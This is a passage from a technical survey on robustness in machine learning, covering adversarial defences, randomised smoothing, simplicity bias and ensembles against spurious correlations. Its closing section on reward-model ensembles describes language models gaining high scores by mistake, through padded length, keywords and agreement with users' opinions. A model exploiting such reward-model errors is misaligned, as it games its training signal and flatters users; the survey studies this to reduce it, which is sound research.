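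Fort also pointed out that the critics had attacked a small demonstration model. The larger, adversarially trained models were never released, so nobody outside the original project has tested the 78.13% and 51.28% reported for them. Fort did attack a stronger ensemble, which used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the critics' 13.6% but less than half of the 46.29% originally reported for a network that combined resolutions and layers. Both sides' tests therefore indicate that AutoAttack greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

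Fort argues that some of the remaining failures should not count, because the perturbation also changes what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the network that the picture of a house showed a road and the picture of a sea showed a mountain. Two selected pictures cannot establish how common this is. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people still classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so such cases probably explain only a small part of an error rate near 80% or 90%.

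### Object-like perturbations as evidence

Much of the defence's appeal came from the images that attacks on it produced. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people will also be robust. When they altered an image of a pear over 400 gradient steps to raise its score for "apple", a new edge divided the pear into two apples. Another attack turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure produced recognisable objects. An ordinary network and a leading adversarially trained one also classified an "apple" made this way as an apple. When the procedure was used to make apples by attacking either of those two networks, only the attacked network classified the results as apples.

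The re-evaluation does not dispute that the perturbations resemble the target class. But the changes to the pear and the cloud could be as large as 128/255, 16 times the usual limit. They show the result of a long series of steps, whereas robustness depends on whether any harmful change exists close to the original picture.

Another experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggests a different reason for the meaningful pictures. They attacked ordinary, non-robust networks with a perturbation written as a sum of components at many resolutions:

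P = P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄

Each component has the stated width in pixels and is enlarged to full size before it is added. When the attack included random shifts and noise, it again produced a recognisable picture of the target. The networks' weights had not changed, so the clearer pictures came from the attack's search method. The defence builds similar resolutions, shifts and noise into the network itself. This probably makes the network's gradients smoother and more object-like, even where fragile patterns still affect the scores.

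In the earlier work on aligned gradients, Ganz and colleagues made networks robust by training them to have object-like gradients. But a network can also get such gradients from the way it processes its input, so the gradients alone don't show that it is robust. Only testing it with a strong attack can show that.

The defence still has some merit, since 11% and 14% accuracy without adversarial training are real improvements over an ordinary network, which has almost no accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255. The multi-resolution search is also useful outside the defence. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) develops it into a way of generating images with CLIP models, which measure how well a picture matches a text, and uses it to transfer artistic styles.

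However, it has not advanced much as a defence. In July 2026, ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, listed it only as a 2024 workshop paper. Other researchers are still looking for robustness without adversarial training. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposed a method based on oscillating networks in September 2026.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can also provide a guarantee that no attack can overturn. Randomised smoothing runs one network on many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, so it is an ensemble over noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an l2 length below

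R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced these votes. For two classes, it is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the picture by a distance d towards that boundary lowers the winning share from p_A to

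Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 61% of the votes, and a perturbation must reach length 0.64 to bring that share down to half. The proof assumes nothing about the network's gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

The guarantee applies to the exact probabilities, which have to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate and accepted a 0.1% risk of error. Each certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet. Predictions without a certificate need far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues also trained the network on noisy pictures, because it has to recognise objects through heavy noise.

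More noise allows larger certificates but makes the pictures harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each picture. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which the chosen noise level stays the same and the radius within which the class stays the same. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated l2 radius. In every case, a diffusion model first removed most of the noise.

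| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0.00% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Chosen for each picture, with fine-tuning | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples, not from successful attacks. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies used here agree, the statistics support a radius of at most about 3.2σ, or 0.8 at the lowest noise level.

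A guarantee against every l-infinity change of 8/255 needs a certified l2 radius of about 1.75. Sun and colleagues certify that radius for only 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best adversarially trained networks keep over 70% accuracy under the strongest known l-infinity attacks of size 8/255. This comparison disadvantages smoothing, because an l2 radius of 1.75 also covers much larger changes to a few pixels, but the gap is still wide. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see, and concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

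Smoothing can also be combined with an ensemble of networks. In *CEAR* (2026), combining the members with a geometric median, which limits the influence of outlying members, gave the best certified results on handwritten digits for small perturbations. For larger ones, giving more weight to the members that remained reliable under heavy noise worked better. Unlike CrossMax, these methods come with certificates, so their measured benefit does not depend on how well an attacker can follow the gradient.

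Neither smoothing nor multiple resolutions would stop a network from relying on the background. Shrinking a photograph of a gull on a lake to 4 by 4 pixels erases the bill but keeps the water. If a network uses the lake to recognise water birds, it may classify nearly all noisy copies of the photograph the same way, which would produce a large certificate.

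## Ensembles against spurious correlations

Even without an attacker, a network that recognises gulls by the lake behind them will fail when a gull lands in a car park. An ensemble could correct the mistake if enough of its members used the bird itself. But networks trained in the ordinary way tend to share a simplicity bias, meaning they learn only the simplest pattern that predicts the label.

### Simplicity bias

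Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this on artificial data, where they could control how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as the feature allows. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

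One of their datasets has 50 input features, of which one is linear and 49 are 5-slab. Each feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. Another dataset stacks a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. The digit is the simple feature.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks the feature's link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. On the stacked pictures, four standard image networks did not use the photographs, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

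The networks used the simple feature even when the complex ones were more reliable. In a version where the linear feature allowed 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, the networks used only the linear one and reached about 95%.

Plain ensembles did not solve the problem. When all the features were equally simple, separately trained networks relied on different ones by chance, and combining ten networks raised test accuracy by roughly 20% from about 75%. When one feature was simple but noisy and the others were complex but reliable, every network relied on the noisy one and misclassified the same examples, so accuracy stayed at 75% with three, five or ten networks.

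Adversarial training did not make networks use the more complex features either. Shah and colleagues tested it on data with ten simpler features that had a narrow gap between the classes and ten more complex ones with a gap three times as wide. A classifier using all twenty could withstand l2 perturbations of up to 0.62, and one using only the simpler features could withstand up to 0.30. Adversarially trained networks reached 100% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.25, using only the simpler features. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the complex ones, the networks did no better than guessing.

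On the stacked pictures, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from almost zero to at least 98%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. However, their table lists accuracies of about 50% with shuffled photographs, which would imply that the networks relied on them, so the column may refer to shuffled digits instead.

These datasets are artificial, and it is a conjecture that real spurious features are usually the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water. They trained small networks on the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained ResNet-50 computes for each picture. One network depended almost entirely on three directions in this 2,048-dimensional space. When they combined those three components of one picture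 with the rest of another, the network predicted the first picture's label 91.5% of the time, close to its ordinary accuracy of 91.9%. The unused directions contained enough information to train another accurate network.

### Training members to use different features

Morwani and colleagues use this result to build an ensemble. After training one network, they find the directions it relies on most and remove them from the data for the next:

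x′ = x − P·x

Here P·x is the part of the input that lies along those directions. If x is (3, 4) and the first network uses only the first coordinate, the second network receives (0, 4).

This made the members' mistakes only slightly more varied. Two ordinary networks on Waterbirds shared about 97% of their mistakes, measured as a proportion of the mistakes made by the network with fewer. With the projection, the overlap was about 85%. The resulting ensemble was more robust to random noise in the features, but Morwani and colleagues did not report its worst-group accuracy. The method also cannot distinguish the bird from the background, so if the first network already uses the bird's shape, the projection removes that from the second network's data.

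Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train all the members together and penalise similar input gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi used a related penalty against attacks. The loss is

sum of the members' classification losses + λ · sum over pairs i ≠ j of ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

where h is the input to the members, often the output of a shared feature extractor, and g_i is member i's highest class score. All the members have to fit the training data, so the penalty pushes them to fit it in different ways.

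They tested this on pictures made of four blocks, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label. Each block had its own test set, in which only that block remained informative. The table gives the best member's accuracy on each test, where guessing would score 50%. The last row shows the same architecture's accuracy when only one block was informative during training.

| Training | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
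|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 independent networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks, penalty on gradient size | 98.9% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 32 networks, penalty on gradient similarity | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| One informative block in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Changing the random starting weights 32 times was not enough to learn a second feature, and neither was an ordinary gradient penalty. With the similarity penalty, the ensemble learned all four features, though each member typically did well on only one test.

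The gains on photographs were much smaller. In one dataset, the training photographs show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them in other places, such as climbing on ice. An ensemble of 64 members trained with the similarity penalty reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for independent members and 64.5% for members trained with a plain gradient penalty. The best single member reached 67.1% with the similarity penalty and 67.0% with the plain gradient penalty. Most of the benefit on this dataset may therefore come from smaller gradients.

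### Disagreement on unlabelled pictures

Members can also learn to differ on pictures from the new setting, even if nobody has labelled them. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network normally and then a second one that has to fit the same training labels but contradict the first on the unlabelled pictures. For two labels, 0 and 1, the penalty on each unlabelled picture is

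A = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both networks at once, but this was unstable.

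If the first network classifies by background, it predicts "land bird" for an unlabelled picture of a gull on grass. The penalty then pushes the second network towards "water bird", which it can learn to predict from the gull's shape. But if the gull is on a lake, the first network correctly predicts "water bird", and the penalty pushes the second towards the wrong answer.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn use a milder condition than Pagliardini and colleagues. They minimise how much one member's predictions on unlabelled pictures reveal about the other's, a quantity called mutual information. If birds and backgrounds occur in every combination equally often, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background agree half the time, and the mutual information between their predictions is zero. The method of Pagliardini and colleagues would still penalise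 that agreement.

The better method therefore depends on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that each method has its own ideal mix of unlabelled pictures, and that accuracy can drop by up to 30 points with a different mix. Someone who doesn't know which feature is spurious will find it hard to check whether the mix is suitable.

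### Choosing the right member

If one ensemble member relies on the bird and another on the lake, both fit the training labels. Accuracy on a held-out set from the same collection cannot distinguish them, because the lake predicts the label there too. Teney and colleagues point out that their activity photographs could equally well be used to train a model to recognise places. The pictures and labels do not determine which task the developer has in mind.

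A few labels from the new setting can be used to choose the better ensemble member. For example, if a member that uses the bird gets 90% of gulls on land right and one that uses the lake gets 10%, ten labelled pictures will almost always identify the better one. Lee, Yao and Finn choose among members this way. An expert could instead inspect the members' saliency maps, but Viviano and colleagues found such maps an unreliable guide on chest X-rays.

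Teney and colleagues often report the member that scored best on the test set, which shows what perfect selection could achieve. On a dataset of seven object classes in four visual styles, the best of 64 members averaged 84.2% accuracy on the style left out of training, compared with 82.9% for the best of the independent networks. Averaging all the members gave only 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for the independent networks. To check that the choice was not just luck, they took the members chosen for their scores on art paintings and tested them on a separate set of photographs. The AUC for detecting horses and people rose from 74.6% to 79.7%, so the chosen members seem to have learnt something more general.

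### Letting spurious features cancel out

An ensemble can use many different spurious features and rely on the resulting errors to offset one another, rather than look for a member that ignores such features. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan et al., 2023) shows that the ensemble can then be correct even when every member is wrong.

In their example, dogs in the training pictures have black fur and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Both networks use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. A test picture shows a brown dog on grass:

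| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The networks agree on the evidence from the shape but disagree on the misleading evidence, so averaging favours the dog.

Their theory gives each feature one vote among three classes. The core features always vote for the right class. In the new setting, each spurious feature loses its link with the label with probability p and then votes for one of the three classes at random. Suppose each network uses two core features and three spurious ones, with no overlap. All three spurious features have to vote for the same wrong class to outvote the core ones. If p is 0.9, this happens 5.4% of the time. For the combined network, with four core and six spurious features, a wrong class wins outright only 1.0% of the time. (Ties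 add further errors in both cases.)

For a network with n_c core and n_s spurious features, accuracy in the new setting rises with

t = (1 − p) · √n_s + n_c / √n_s

Combining two such networks with no shared spurious features multiplies t by √2. If they share all their spurious features, t does not change.

Learning more spurious features without more core features can still make a network worse. With p at 0.9 and two core features, raising the number of spurious features from 3 to 12 lowers t from 1.33 to 0.92. The ensemble does better because the core features keep their share of the votes while the misleading votes become more scattered. But an ensemble can do worse than its better member if the other has learnt no core features.

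Lin and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit in training. When the link broke with probability 0.7 in testing, two networks had 71.1% and 71.8% accuracy, and their ensemble had 78.6%. At a probability of 0.9, the networks had 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble had 29.3%. With only one patch, combining the networks made little difference, because both had learnt the same shortcut. A dataset in which nearly every water bird appears in front of a lake is closer to the single-patch case.

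### When one member is too confident

Lin and colleagues also studied WiSE-FT, which averages a CLIP model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, instead of averaging two networks' outputs. The averaged model correctly classified many pictures that both original models got wrong.

This cancellation works poorly if one model gives much larger scores than the other. In the brown dog example, tripling the second network's scores would change the averages to 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, so the ensemble would choose the camel. Fine-tuned CLIP had this problem. On one difficult test set, its average confidence was above 70% but its accuracy was 37%.

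The remedy, BANG, makes the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging. It uses label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to, for example, 0.8 and splits the remainder among the other classes. It also uses Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
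| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Label smoothing and Mixup also improved the fine-tuned model itself, to 56.6% on the shifted sets, which could explain BANG's gain. But dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging gave nearly the same benefit, which supports the explanation based on confidence. The shifted sets include sketches and other unusual pictures, so these results measure more than reliance on spurious features.

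### When plain ensembles help

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested ordinary ensembles while varying how hard the shortcut was to learn. The pictures show black digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit has its own set of 1 to 64 backgrounds, so a network can classify every training picture by memorising which background belongs to which digit. More backgrounds make this shortcut harder to learn.

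The main test uses the same backgrounds but pairs them with different digits. A separate test uses new backgrounds. The table shows results for small networks with about 62,000 weights each.

| Test | Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds reassigned | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Backgrounds reassigned | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| New backgrounds | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% |

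With eight backgrounds per digit, the share of answers that matched the background's former digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With fewer backgrounds, nearly all the networks relied on the shortcut, so averaging could not remove it. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network was already more than 91% accurate. Ensembles helped most between these extremes, where the accuracy of a small ensemble also depended most on which networks it contained. Most of the gain came from adding a second network.

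These results used squared error as the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, one network reached about 38% accuracy at eight backgrounds and an ensemble of eight networks reached about 37%. The largest gain from ensembling at any number of backgrounds was 5.3 points. The benefit therefore depends on the loss as well as the number of backgrounds.

One larger network can also be more accurate than an ensemble with a similar total number of weights. With 16 backgrounds per digit, one network with 369,000 weights was 25.4 points more accurate than a pair with 349,000 in total, although the confidence interval ran from 7.4 to 42.5 points. Hidayat also excluded 6 of the 20 runs for the smaller architecture and 1 of the 10 for the larger one, because those networks had not fitted the ordinary test data. With eight backgrounds per digit, however, this larger network was only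 26.6% accurate on its own, far below the smallest network's 71.3%, perhaps because it could memorise more backgrounds.

Memorising eight particular photographs is different from learning that water goes with water birds. A real dataset may contain photographs of thousands of lakes, but "water" can still be a simple feature that every network learns. The number of backgrounds in this experiment therefore cannot predict how well an ensemble will do on natural pictures.

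### Worst-group results on photographs

*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza et al., 2023) trained 20 ResNet-18s, differing only in the random elements of training, to recognise blond hair in images of celebrity faces. About 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of the blond people are men. Combining the networks raised average accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%, and accuracy on blond men, the under-represented group, from 9.4% to 21.8%.

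The relative gain is large, but the ensemble still misclassified almost four out of five pictures in that group. Yang and colleagues used density smoothing on a similar hair-colour task and got far higher worst-group accuracy. The set-ups differ, but a plain ensemble looks like a weak remedy when nearly all its members make the same mistake.

Ko and colleagues attribute the uneven gain to disagreement between ensemble members, since averaging can change an answer only where members differ. On CIFAR-100, their networks disagreed more on the ten least accurate classes than on the ten most accurate. An ensemble of 20 ResNet-18 networks raised accuracy from 49.7% to 59.1% on the worst classes and from 92.0% to 94.2% on the best. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, while accuracy on the worst classes kept improving up to 50. But a class can be difficult without any spurious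 feature, so this is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

Ensembles are not guaranteed to help the worst-served group most. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that in facial analysis, ensembles raised accuracy for both groups but more for one than the other, which made the results less equal on measures that compare groups. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise even as the gap between groups widens.

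### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have the same limits. Reinforcement learning favours answers with high scores, including answers whose scores are high by mistake. Averaging several reward models reduces this problem if their errors differ.

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, and a reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average. Averaging the scores of four reward models with independent errors halves this overestimate to about 1.25. If half of each model's error variance is shared by all of them, the overestimate falls only to about 2.0, and it would stay at about 1.8 or above however many models were added.

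A more cautious rule than averaging is to use the lowest score any member gives. If three models score a padded answer 9, 8 and 3, the average is 6.7 but the lowest score is 3. This protects against an error as long as at least one member does not make it. If all three have learnt to favour long answers, they might give 9, 8 and 8, and neither rule would help much.

Ensemble members are likely to share errors when they learn from the same human comparisons. Ng and colleagues list several cues besides length that reward models can exploit, including particular keywords and agreement with the user's opinions. Giving each member different random starting weights does not remove these patterns from the data. Training each member on a different person's comparisons could make the errors more varied but would not remove a bias that all those people share.
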